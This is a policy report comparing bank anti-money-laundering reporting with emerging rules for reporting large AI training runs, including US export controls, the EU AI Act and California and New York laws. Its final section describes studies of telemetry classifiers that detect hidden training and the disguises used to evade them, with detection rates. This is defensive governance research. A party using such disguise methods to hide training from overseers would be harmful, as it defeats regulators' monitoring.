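For about fifteen years after the Bank Secrecy Act, many banks paid little attention to it, and the Treasury seldom punished them. This changed in February 1985, when the First National Bank of Boston pleaded guilty to failing to report about $1.2 billion in cash shipments to and from foreign banks. The bank had also exempted companies controlled by a local organised-crime family from cash reporting.

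The fine was only $500,000, but the case drew wide publicity. Dozens of other banks came forward to admit violations, and within a year the Treasury had fined Crocker National Bank $2.25 million and Bank of America $4.75 million. CTR filings rose from hundreds of thousands a year in the early 1980s to several million by the end of the decade. The penalties contributed to this increase, as did Congress's decision in 1986 to make money laundering itself a crime and outlaw structuring. By 2002 institutions were filing 12.9 million CTRs a year.

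Stricter enforcement also gave banks a reason to report too much. Suppose preparing a report costs a bank $500, and failing to report a real money launderer costs it $1 million on average in fines and legal fees. The bank then saves money by reporting any customer it thinks has more than a 1 in 2,000 chance of being a launderer (500 ÷ 1,000,000). If the cost of missing a launderer doubles, that threshold falls to 1 in 4,000. The economist Előd Takáts modelled this problem in the 2000s and called it "crying wolf". Investigators with limited time receive so many weak reports that they can't pick out the strong ones, and beyond a certain point higher fines make the reports less informative. One remedy he proposed was to charge banks a fee for each report.

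Bankers call this defensive reporting. It's difficult to measure because nobody can observe how suspicious a bank really was, but there are signs of it. Large and regional banks told GAO that they make little use of the exemptions for low-risk businesses, because applying an exemption takes more time and carries more legal risk than filing the CTR. One large bank collects the details of people making cash transactions of $500 or more, in case several add up to $10,000. According to the law firm Orrick (2026), the June letter from House Republicans complained that compliance money goes into "liability mitigation" rather than identifying risk.

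Fear of penalties has not made every bank report enough. In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to money-laundering and reporting offences and agreed to pay about $3 billion. For more than six years its automated system had failed to monitor 92 per cent of its transaction volume, worth about $18 trillion. During that time banks as a group sent FinCEN millions of reports about harmless customers, and the total number of filings did not show that one of the country's largest banks was missing drug money.

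### The FinCEN Files

In September 2020 BuzzFeed News, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists and more than a hundred other news organisations began publishing stories based on over 2,100 leaked SARs, most of them filed between 2011 and 2017. In these reports, banks had flagged more than $2 trillion in transactions as suspicious, though nobody had proved that all of them were criminal.

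The stories embarrassed both banks and government. Large banks had reported clients and then kept moving their money, sometimes for years, and the reports had often led to no visible action. JPMorgan had let a company move more than $1 billion through a London account without knowing who owned the company, and learned only later that the owner might be a gangster on the FBI's most-wanted list. In about half of the reports, the bank lacked information about at least one party. The journalists calculated that banks had typically filed about five and a half months after the suspicious activity began. These delays did not necessarily break the rules, because the 30-day deadline starts when the bank detects the activity.

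The leaked reports were not a fair sample. They made up less than 0.02 per cent of the SARs filed in those years, and officials had collected many of them for congressional inquiries into Russian interference in the 2016 election. They show that the system could fail badly in important cases, but not how often it did.

Natalie Mayflower Sours Edwards, a senior adviser at FinCEN, was a source of the leak. Prosecutors charged her in October 2018 with giving SARs to a journalist, almost two years before the FinCEN Files appeared. The reports in her case concerned, among other matters, Paul Manafort, who had chaired Donald Trump's 2016 campaign; his associate Richard Gates; and Russian diplomatic accounts. She pleaded guilty to conspiracy in January 2020, according to Schulte Roth & Zabel's *US Government Continues to Penalize Unauthorized Disclosures of Suspicious Activity Reports* (2020). Prosecutors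 alleged that an associate director who supervised her had taken part, but had not charged that person by then. Edwards said she was a whistleblower and had tried official channels first. In June 2021 a judge sentenced her to six months in prison.

Schulte Roth & Zabel, a law firm, counted at least two earlier prosecutions for disclosing suspicious activity reports (SARs). In 2011 a jury convicted a bank employee of bribery and of revealing a SAR to its subject, and he received six months in prison. In 2019 an IRS analyst named Fry admitted giving a California lawyer SARs about Michael Cohen, then President Trump's personal attorney. Fry received five years' probation and a $5,000 fine.

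Three prosecutions in about a decade is few for a system that receives millions of SARs a year, although prosecutors can only charge the leakers they find. In all three cases the person responsible had access through their job, so encryption or a stronger password would not have stopped them. The threat of prison did not stop them either, and the authorities could not make the leaked information secret again. None of the cases involved a business rival of the bank's client, which is mildly reassuring for an AI developer, but few bank clients have secrets worth as much to a competitor as the plans for a large training run.

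### The argument over reform

Banks, privacy advocates and many lawmakers want fewer reports, while most law enforcement agencies want to keep the ones they have. Anthony objects mainly on principle, arguing that the state should need a warrant to see financial records, and 83 per cent of Americans agreed in a Cato survey. He also wrote that 20.5 million of the 27.5 million reports banks filed in 2024 were only about large cash transactions (Anthony, 2026).

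An estimated 76 per cent of the agencies in GAO's survey thought that a higher CTR threshold would harm their ability to fight crime. Many officials said that the rule works partly by changing criminals' behaviour. Criminals who split up their cash to avoid a CTR risk a SAR, so the rule can help catch people who never appear in a CTR. IRS-CI rejected GAO's suggestion that the Treasury could raise the threshold without making CTRs less valuable. The deterrence argument is plausible, and access figures cannot refute it. It would be more persuasive if the agencies had measured the effect, and it does not explain why $10,000 is still the right threshold after fifty years of inflation.

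The main proposal in the Senate is the STREAMLINE Act, which the Republican senators Tim Scott and John Kennedy introduced in 2025. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, it would raise the CTR threshold to $30,000 and the SAR thresholds from $5,000 to $10,000 and from $2,000 to $3,000. The Treasury would adjust the CTR threshold for inflation every five years. On GAO's figures, a $30,000 threshold would remove between 65 and 90 per cent of CTRs. A similar House bill passed its committee by 30 votes to 24 in January 2026, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2026), and went to the full House in March.

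In April 2026 FinCEN proposed a different approach, a rule on compliance programmes that would let banks direct more effort to high-risk customers. Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance* explains that once a bank had set up an adequate programme, the authorities would generally act against it only for a "significant or systemic failure" to maintain that programme. If the rule worked as intended, banks would have less reason to file reports defensively over small doubts. The proposal did not change the reporting thresholds, and House Republicans called this deeply disappointing in their letter. Roland reported that members of both parties pressed Gacki on this at the 21 July hearing, where she said the thresholds might rise.

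The FACT Coalition, which campaigns against financial secrecy, warned at the time of the hearing that the Treasury was deregulating without giving equal weight to illicit finance and national security. Three weeks later, FinCEN permanently exempted American companies from reporting their beneficial owners to it (Morrison Foerster, *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly*, 2026). A compute provider would therefore have no complete federal register in which to check who controls an American customer.

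Policy has moved in both directions. In 2025 FinCEN ordered money services businesses in areas along the Mexican border to report cash transactions above $200. One small business expected its reports to rise from nine a week to 50,000, Anthony told Congress. A federal court in Texas blocked the order, comparing it to "using a blunderbuss to target a fly". FinCEN then reissued it with a $1,000 threshold, and in September 2026 renewed it for a smaller area until March 2027. Two months later, Law360 reported, the agency withdrew a 2020 plan to require financial institutions to collect identifying information on much smaller international transfers.

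By late October 2026 the programme rule was still a proposal, and the national threshold for currency transaction reports was still $10,000. FinCEN continued to impose penalties, and in August it fined UBS Financial Services $125 million for wilful violations, its largest penalty against a broker-dealer.

### Lessons for other reporting schemes

A regulator that wants to know whether its reports are useful has to record from the beginning what officials do with them. This would be much easier for AI training than for cash. If only the largest runs were reportable, a regulator might receive dozens of reports a year instead of 20 million, and an official could read each one and note what came of it. More of the reports would also be relevant. Almost all large cash deposits are lawful and of no interest to the police, whereas the regulator wants to know about very large training runs even when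 the developer has done nothing wrong.

The banks' experience suggests that reports triggered by a measurable quantity work better than reports that depend on suspicion. Quantity-based reports cost less to produce, and they leave a provider less room to protect itself by reporting every customer that seems slightly unusual. If a law required reports of suspicious computing and penalised only missed reports, providers would have a reason to over-report, and each unnecessary report would expose an honest developer's plans to more people.

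Someone also has to check that the reports are complete. TD Bank's failures lasted for years because regulators depended on the bank's own monitoring to find suspicious payments. A regulator of AI computing would have the same problem if it relied only on providers' reports and had no independent figure, such as the number of chips in a data centre, to compare with the reported total.

The Edwards case is a reason to plan for leaks by people authorized to see the reports. The most dependable protection is to leave sensitive details out of the reports, since an official cannot leak a developer's code or training methods that the government never received.

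## What must compute providers and AI developers already report?

As of December 2026, neither American federal law nor European Union law requires a compute provider to tell the government that a customer is training a very large model. The US Commerce Department proposed requiring this in 2024, for foreign customers only, but never completed the rule. Since November 2026, American export rules have required data centres abroad to find out whether their biggest customers belong to companies from China and certain other countries. Several jurisdictions, including the EU and California, impose duties based on the size of a training run, but these apply to developers, who calculate the size themselves.

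### American plans from 2021 to 2025

The American effort began as a response to hackers who rented servers from American cloud companies, often through foreign resellers and under false names, and abandoned them before investigators could trace the attacks. In January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to write rules requiring cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and keep records about them. The department would also be able to restrict accounts held by particular foreigners, or accounts from countries where abuse was common.

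President Biden extended the plan to AI in October 2023 with Executive Order 14110, which created several duties to report to the Commerce Department:

- Developers had to report plans to train any model with more than 10²⁶ operations, how they protected the model's parameters, and the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³.
- Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second had to report its location and total power.
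- Cloud companies would have to report foreign customers who trained a large model that could help with malicious hacking. Until the department settled on a definition, this too meant a model above 10²⁶ operations.

The duty on developers took effect quickly. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government demand information from industry. In January 2024 the White House announced that the department had used the law to compel reports from developers of the most powerful systems. In September 2024 the department proposed making these reports quarterly, but it did not finish that rule before Biden left office.

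The duty on cloud companies needed its own regulation, which the department proposed on 29 January 2024. Every American cloud company, and each of its foreign resellers, would have needed a written programme for identifying customers. For each foreign customer, the company would have collected a name, an address, the means and source of payment, an email address, a telephone number and the IP addresses used to access the account. It would also have identified the customer's beneficial owners, using the Treasury's 25 per cent test, and certified its programme to the department every year. Americans would have faced questions too, because a company can't know whether a customer is foreign without checking.

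If a foreign customer had used its service for a reportable training run, the cloud company would have had 15 days to report it, the same deadline banks have for a currency transaction report. The report would have included the customer's name, the estimated number of operations, the expected start and finish dates, and information about the customer's training practices and cybersecurity. The company would have had to ask the customer about its training practices, so it would have learned more than its billing records could show.

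The department accepted comments until the end of April 2024 and had published no final rule when Biden's term ended. Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, which ended the developers' reports and removed the main basis for reports on foreign training runs. He left his own Order 13984 in place, so the department could still finish the part of the proposal on customers' identities. It does not appear to have done so, and the proposal is not binding.

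### Why renting a chip was not an export

The government could also reach foreign customers through export law, but that law had the gap Egan and Heim pointed out in 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, decides who needs a licence to send American goods, software and technology abroad. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in January 2009 that its regulations did not cover computing power supplied through the cloud, and reaffirmed this in 2014. On this view, customers were buying a service, and the hardware they used was not being shipped to them.

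As a result, by 2026 a company headquartered in China could generally rent advanced chips from a data centre in Malaysia without anyone needing a licence, although BIS required a licence to sell it the same chips, even if they were going to a third country. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), a legal commentary from June, advised exporters to trace each buyer's ultimate beneficial owners because of the sales rule. BIS had narrowed the gap between sales and rentals a little in May 2025, when it warned that a provider might need a licence if it knew that a customer would train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

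Some members of Congress wanted to close the gap with the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control access to chips over a network as it controls their shipment. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate. The bill leaves the details to later regulations, so it would not by itself require any cloud company to report a training run.

That same month BIS wrote know-your-customer checks into the conditions for selling certain chips to China. Among other conditions listed in the Federal Register (2026), the buyer must have "rigorous" procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely, and the company applying for the licence must name remote users with links to China, Russia or six other places. A data centre that bought its chips without such a licence had no equivalent duty.

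### The remote-access rule of November 2026

BIS published a much broader rule on 19 November 2026. It took effect the same day, but because it is an "interim final rule", BIS may still change it in response to public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. BIS announced in a press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. (A recent executive order directed agencies to call AI "super intelligence".) In *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, said he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written.

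The rule controls the chips rather than their rental, so BIS did not have to declare that renting out a chip is an export. A company now needs a licence to export advanced AI chips, re-export them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a foreign country, if it knows that a data centre will use them to supply a "significant" amount of computing power to certain customers. Those customers are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo (BIS's D:5 list), which includes China and Russia. According to Wiley's alert, the rule substantially narrows the earlier position but does not entirely overturn it.

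#### How much computing power counts

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the export-control measure that multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the bit length of each operation. About 760 Nvidia H100 chips have this capacity, whether they are in one data centre or spread over several linked ones. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres are linked if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The law firm advises companies with several sites to consider whether BIS might count those sites together, and whether to keep the machines that serve Chinese customers separate from the rest.

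TPP measures capacity but not how long a customer uses it. A customer that uses 11 million TPP for a year falls below the threshold, even though it may do far more computing than one that exceeds the threshold by using 13 million for a weekend. The Biden and European thresholds for training runs are based on total operations instead.

#### What a data centre has to find out

In its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security tells data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers. They must check whether persons in Macau or the D:5 countries directly or indirectly own or control a customer.

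This is close to what a bank does with a new corporate client. If a start-up in Singapore wants to rent 1,000 chips, the data centre has to trace the start-up's ownership up to its ultimate parent and establish where that parent has its headquarters. These checks cover more than the licence test does. They should reveal a Chinese investor with a minority stake, for example, even though the stake alone would not give the start-up a Chinese parent.

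A company can't avoid the export regulations by declining to ask questions. The regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability that something is true, and officials may infer that awareness from a company's deliberate avoidance of the facts. Banks face a similar standard for reporting suspicious activity. But a bank's report does not in itself block a payment, whereas a data centre that learns a customer has a Chinese parent company must get a licence or keep the customer below the threshold.

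The duty continues after the chips arrive. If a data centre that served only European customers begins supplying large amounts of computing power to a Chinese-owned customer, its owner or operator then needs a licence. Morrison Foerster notes that this holds even if the company that now has the chips took no part in the original sale. The rule also covers foreign-made servers containing American chips, however small the share of American content.

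#### Existing customers and exempt ones

Data centres that were already serving such customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions", which could leave a company that depends on American chips unable to replace or expand its machines. BIS decides applications case by case. The rule also makes assertions about whether earlier arrangements of this kind were legal, which Morrison Foerster calls significant but contestable.

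The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS reasons that these don't pose the same threat to national security. The exception could be hard to enforce because it depends on what the customer does with the chips, which the data centre normally can't see. A customer could say it is building a product recommender and use some of the same chips to train a language model.

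#### Records and reports

Export regulations already require companies to keep records of controlled transactions for five years and to produce them when BIS asks. Under a new rule, BIS also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Shipments to companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if they are reported. Morrison Foerster writes that the exporter, re-exporter or transferor must make the reports, and Stan writes that they are monthly.

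The BIS summary of the rule mentions no regular report about cloud customers. BIS would usually learn about a customer when a data centre applied for a licence to serve it. A data centre that has checked all its customers and found no reason to apply does not share its findings unless investigators ask for them. This protects customers' privacy, but BIS has no routine way to notice that a data centre has done its checks badly.

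BIS also plans to put pressure on governments. It will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing in the American export-control system. Unlike the Financial Action Task Force's listings, these would be the decisions of one government.

#### Three customers at one data centre

Suppose a data centre in Malaysia has enough American chips for three new customers. The first, a Singaporean software company whose ultimate parent is in Shenzhen, wants 15 million TPP to train a language model, so the data centre needs a licence to serve it. The second, a fashion retailer with a parent in Shanghai, wants 20 million TPP to recommend clothes to shoppers, and the exception covers it. The third, a French AI laboratory, wants 600 million TPP for three months, enough for a training run of more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The data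 centre must establish that the laboratory is really French, but after that it needs no licence under the remote-access rule and has nothing to report.

The French run is by far the largest of the three and the most relevant to a rule about frontier AI. The American rule screens customers by where they are headquartered. It doesn't require anyone to measure a training run, or even to establish that one is happening, because it treats training and inference alike.

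The rule also seems to leave out Chinese companies that rent chips in data centres in the United States, because a chip that never leaves the country is not exported. The abandoned 2024 proposal would have covered those customers, as it applied to American cloud companies.

### Europe's duty to notify

The EU's AI Act puts the reporting duty on the developer. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk. Article 52 gives the developer two weeks to notify the European Commission, counted from when the model passes the threshold or when the developer learns that it will, whichever comes first. Since developers of large models plan their computing in advance, the Commission should often hear about a run before it ends. These duties have applied since August 2025, although developers of models already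 on the market then have until August 2027 to comply.

The developer's notification must include the information that shows the model meets the criterion. The developer may also argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties for such models no longer apply. If not, the developer must test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission publishes a list of models with systemic risk but must respect trade secrets in doing so.

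Developers of general-purpose models must also keep technical documentation and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request, with an exception for some open-source models that pose no systemic risk. The documentation covers the number of operations used in training, the training time, the design of the model, and where the training data came from. The Act requires officials to keep this confidential, but a leak would reveal more about a developer's methods than if the developer had reported only its name and a FLOP total.

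The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself (with access to the source code if necessary), and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for incorrect or misleading answers to its requests. This gives developers a strong reason to be truthful about models the Commission knows about.

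Finding a model that its developer hasn't reported is harder. The Commission may designate a model on its own initiative, including after an alert from its panel of independent scientists, but the Act doesn't require cloud companies to report who is using their chips. The Act also applies mainly to models that developers put on the European market, so a company that trained a very large model and used it only internally could argue that it had no duty to notify the Commission.

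South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, similarly requires developers of the largest systems (the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP) to assess risks and send the results to the government. As in Europe, developers calculate their own compute totals.

### California and New York

California almost adopted know-your-customer rules for computing power in 2024. The state legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have applied to anyone operating a large computing cluster. When a customer used enough computing power to train a model the bill covered, the operator would have had to record the customer's identity, payment details and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. The operator would have kept these records for seven years and been able to shut down the customer's work. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, mainly because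 he objected to regulating models by size and cost.

SB 53, which California adopted a year later, imposes no duties on cluster operators. It has been in force since 1 January 2026 and applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. They must publish a report about each new model of this size when they release it. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the office regular summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally.

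None of these documents has to give the compute figure. A company that publishes a report under SB 53 reveals, at most, that its model passed 10²⁶ operations. This protects developers' secrets well, but the state has no number to check. The choice of threshold also matters more than it did when legislators drafted the law. If McCandlish's figures cover all stages of training, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 are too small to be "frontier models" in California, though the company still has duties under the law if it has ever trained a larger one.

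New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, will apply from 1 January 2027. As amended, it has nearly the same scope as California's law, with the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and the same revenue test for large developers. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. Large developers will also have to identify themselves and their owners in a statement filed with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks. This makes New York's rules closer to the bank model than California's, but the developer provides the information, and the cloud company that rents it the chips has no role.

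### Bills before Congress

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) by the news outlet Transformer. None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

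- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards in its revised form.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before they release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

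All three proposals mainly concern developers and their models rather than the companies that rent out chips. A regulator with the power to approve models would learn a lot about the developers that came forward, but it would still need a way to find those that didn't, and the proposed evaluations would help little with that. The SAFE AI Act would be the most intrusive of the three for trade secrets, and perhaps the most useful for verifying a training run, because evaluators inside a company could examine its computing records directly.

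### How the duties compare with a bank's

A bank links a client's name to a transaction, but for AI computing the law splits this work between data centres and developers. Data centres abroad must investigate who owns their customers but don't have to measure training runs. Developers measure their own runs, and no provider has to confirm the result. Only the 2024 proposal would have required providers to report both the customer's identity and the size of the run.

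| Duty | In force in December 2026? | Who must act | What triggers it | What the state receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's customer checks | Yes | Bank | A new account, with monitoring afterwards | Records on request |
| Bank's currency transaction report | Yes | Bank | More than $10,000 in cash in a day | Names and amounts, within 15 days |
| Bank's suspicious activity report | Yes | Bank | Suspicion about $5,000 or more | Names, amounts and an explanation, usually within 30 days |
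| US proposal on cloud customers (2024) | No | American cloud companies and their foreign resellers | Any foreign customer; a report only for large training runs | Yearly certification; customer's name, FLOP estimate and dates of the run |
| US remote-access rule (2026) | Yes | Chip exporters and data centres abroad | More than 12,000,000 TPP for customers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country | Licence applications; records on request |
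| EU AI Act | Yes | Developer | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Notification within two weeks; technical documents on request |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Developer | More than 10²⁶ operations | Incident reports, and risk summaries from large developers |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Developer | More than 10²⁶ operations | Incident reports within 72 hours, and ownership statements from large developers |

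## What can a compute provider tell without looking inside the customer's work?

A cloud company can calculate the most computing a customer could have done from the customer's billing records. It can often tell from electricity use and network traffic whether the chips were training a model, but not what the model is for.

### What the provider's records contain

Heim and colleagues studied the privacy policies of large and small compute providers and interviewed six providers in late 2023 and early 2024. The researchers sorted the information available to providers into five categories.

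| Category | Examples | Does the provider have it? | Can a customer falsify or disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, billing address, payment card, IP addresses, times of access | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Cluster | Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, by running the job less efficiently |
| Machine | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | Partly, by running the job less efficiently |
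| Workload | Code, training data, settings | No | Not applicable |

The billing records are the most reliable because a customer can use only the chips that the provider has allocated to it. The provider also knows which machines can exchange data at high speed and meters the data entering and leaving the cluster. It sees less when it rents out "bare-metal" machines, on which the customer installs all the software, because readings from inside those machines are hard to collect. The provider still runs the network, however.

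Contracts that bar a provider from accessing a customer's workload generally make exceptions when the customer agrees, the law requires access or the cluster needs maintenance. Confidential computing protects the code and data more strongly, but the provider can still see how many chips the customer uses, for how many hours, and how much electricity they draw.

### From chip-hours to FLOP

Suppose a customer rents 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days. The bill shows 21.6 million chip-hours (10,000 × 24 × 90). An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per hour, so the chips could have done at most:

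21.6 million × 3.6 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The total is about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation, 2.3 × 10²⁵ at 30 per cent and 3.9 × 10²⁵ at 50 per cent. A provider that does not read the chips' internal counters has to assume a utilisation rate.

This uncertainty matters more when the customer is close to a legal threshold. The customer in this example passes the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP at any utilisation above 13 per cent, so the provider hardly needs to know the actual utilisation. With 40,000 chips, the same customer would pass California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP only if utilisation exceeded 32 per cent, and the provider could not tell from the bill alone whether it had.

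The peak speed also depends on the number format. The figure of 10¹⁵ is for 16-bit numbers, and an H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which some developers use for part of their training. At that speed, 10,000 chips could do up to 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, which is above California's threshold. A cautious provider would base its upper limit on the fastest format the chip supports. The export-control measure, TPP, largely avoids this problem because it multiplies speed by bit length, but the European and Californian thresholds count every operation equally, regardless of bit length.

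Another reason chip-hours give an upper limit is that the bill covers everything the customer did, including failed attempts, small experiments and serving finished models. Egan and Heim estimated that developing a model may take two to four times as much compute as the training run itself. If the customer used 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total, the training run would account for between 0.8 × 10²⁵ and 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the provider could not tell whether the run had passed the EU threshold.

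Chips contain counters that record how many instructions they execute. A provider with access to them can narrow the range by replacing the assumed utilisation with a measured one. Measuring memory traffic and power draw also helps, although power draw does not rise in proportion to the amount of arithmetic. Even an exact count of the customer's operations would include some that contributed nothing to the final model.

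European developers can use much the same calculation in their own reports. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), they must keep records of how they estimated their training compute, and may base the estimate on either the hardware they used or the model's design. If a developer used the hardware method, a regulator could compare the developer's figure directly with the provider's chip-hours.

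### A running count for each customer

Egan and Heim's running count would warn the provider when a customer reaches 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. A customer with 40,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation uses about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day. If the threshold is 10²⁶, the warnings come after 36 and 58 days, and the customer crosses the threshold after 72. The provider has two weeks after the second warning to complete its checks. If they are unfinished when the customer reaches the threshold, Egan and Heim would have the provider cut the customer off.

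Heim and Egan expected few customers to come near the threshold without crossing it, because most would use very little compute and a handful of frontier developers would use far more than the threshold from the start. Two months later, they supported this with figures in a comment to the Bureau of Industry and Security, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (2023). They calculated that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 48,000 H100s for 60 days and cost at least $350 million at the prices of the time.

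This expectation is hard to test directly because cloud companies do not publish how much compute each customer uses. It still looks reasonable at 10²⁶ for a customer's total use. A developer with the capacity of the largest data centre in Epoch AI's records, about 700,000 H100s, would pass 10²⁶ in roughly four days at 40 per cent utilisation. It would pass that level whether it was training a model or answering questions, so a provider could use the warnings to identify a very large customer but not to learn anything about its training runs.

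The expectation is weaker for single runs. If most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, as McCandlish said, a company's total use can be far above the threshold while most of its models stay below it.

Total computing use is even weaker evidence of a large training run at the EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. According to WilmerHale, a significant number of developers had trained models above that level by July 2025. A company that rents 1,000 H100s for a year to run a chatbot would also pass it without training anything, assuming 40 per cent utilisation. At that level, a provider needs some way to tell training from other work.

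### Telling training from other work

Training a model uses chips differently from running it to answer questions, which is called inference. Inference uses a forward pass, in which the model processes data in one direction. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. The chips then update the parameters. Memory speed limits this step, and power draw typically dips during it.

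Network traffic also differs between large training runs and services for the public. Heim and Egan note that a large training run needs fast connections among thousands of chips, which exchange data at regular intervals but send little outside the cluster. A service for the public can run on many small groups of chips in different places. It sends a steady stream of short messages to many internet addresses, and its activity often falls at night.

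Researchers have used such signals to train classifiers, programs that sort jobs into categories. Heim and colleagues cited one that identified AI workloads across ten model designs with 95 per cent accuracy, using records of more than 3,000 jobs from an MIT computing centre. They warned that researchers had mostly generated such data themselves on a few types of machine, and that even a 5 per cent error rate might be too high if mistakes led to reports to a regulator. In April 2026, Ansari found that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against customers who disguise their work, or published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use.

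Two studies have since filled part of that gap. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop chip to the B200. Training accounted for 867 runs and inference for 352, and the rest were other work such as cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and scientific simulation. They read nine signals once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and how busy the chip was. Their classifier was right 98.2 per cent of the time. It missed about 1 per cent of training and mistook about 3 per cent of other work for training.

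Whether a 3 per cent false-alarm rate is a serious problem depends on how many jobs the provider checks. Suppose a provider has ten large training runs and 20,000 jobs that are not training. If it classifies everything, it will wrongly flag about 600 jobs. If it first uses its billing records to set aside every customer with fewer than 5,000 linked chips, perhaps 40 customers that are not training will remain, and it will wrongly flag about one. Staff could ask that customer what it is doing.

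Rahman and Tajdari also tried to fool their own classifier over five rounds. They slowed the chips down, made training look like cryptocurrency mining, and hid short bursts of training among long stretches of inference. After each round they retrained the classifier on the new tricks. It then averaged 95 per cent accuracy on types of disguise it had not been trained on, provided the evader had not studied its inner workings. When the evader had studied them, it caught between 43 and 87 per cent of these disguises.

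Training spread over several chips was harder to hide, and the classifier caught at least 99.6 per cent of it. This is encouraging because frontier runs always use many chips, but the largest machine in the study had eight, and a frontier cluster has thousands of times as many.

The same study assumes that the readings are genuine. This is plausible when a provider monitors a tenant, because the provider controls the underlying machine, but less plausible when the owner of the chips is hiding something and could send false readings. For that case, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used a sensor that an inspector could own. They clamped it around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings a second for five seconds at a time.

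From 930 such recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models it had not seen before. They then tested four disguises, each time training the classifier on the other three. It caught three of the disguises at least 99 per cent of the time. The most successful disguise mixed inference with brief updates to a small set of added parameters, and the classifier caught it only 48 to 88 per cent of the time. Adding a rule that looked for the dip in power during an update raised this to at least 98 per cent.

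Disguise also slowed training in these tests, by 28 to 69 per cent compared with ordinary training of the whole model. At those rates, a developer would need 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chip-hours to process the same amount of training data. The extra hours would appear on the bill, which is the record a customer is least able to falsify.

Faster measurement poses a greater risk to customers' privacy. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover a model's design and even its parameters. Readings taken once a second reveal far less, so a developer could reasonably accept them and still object to a sensor on its power cables.

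*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores another approach for cases where neither the machine's owner nor the chip's own counters can be trusted. It uses timing and memory behaviour to estimate whether a chip is busy, which is easier than determining whether it is training a model.

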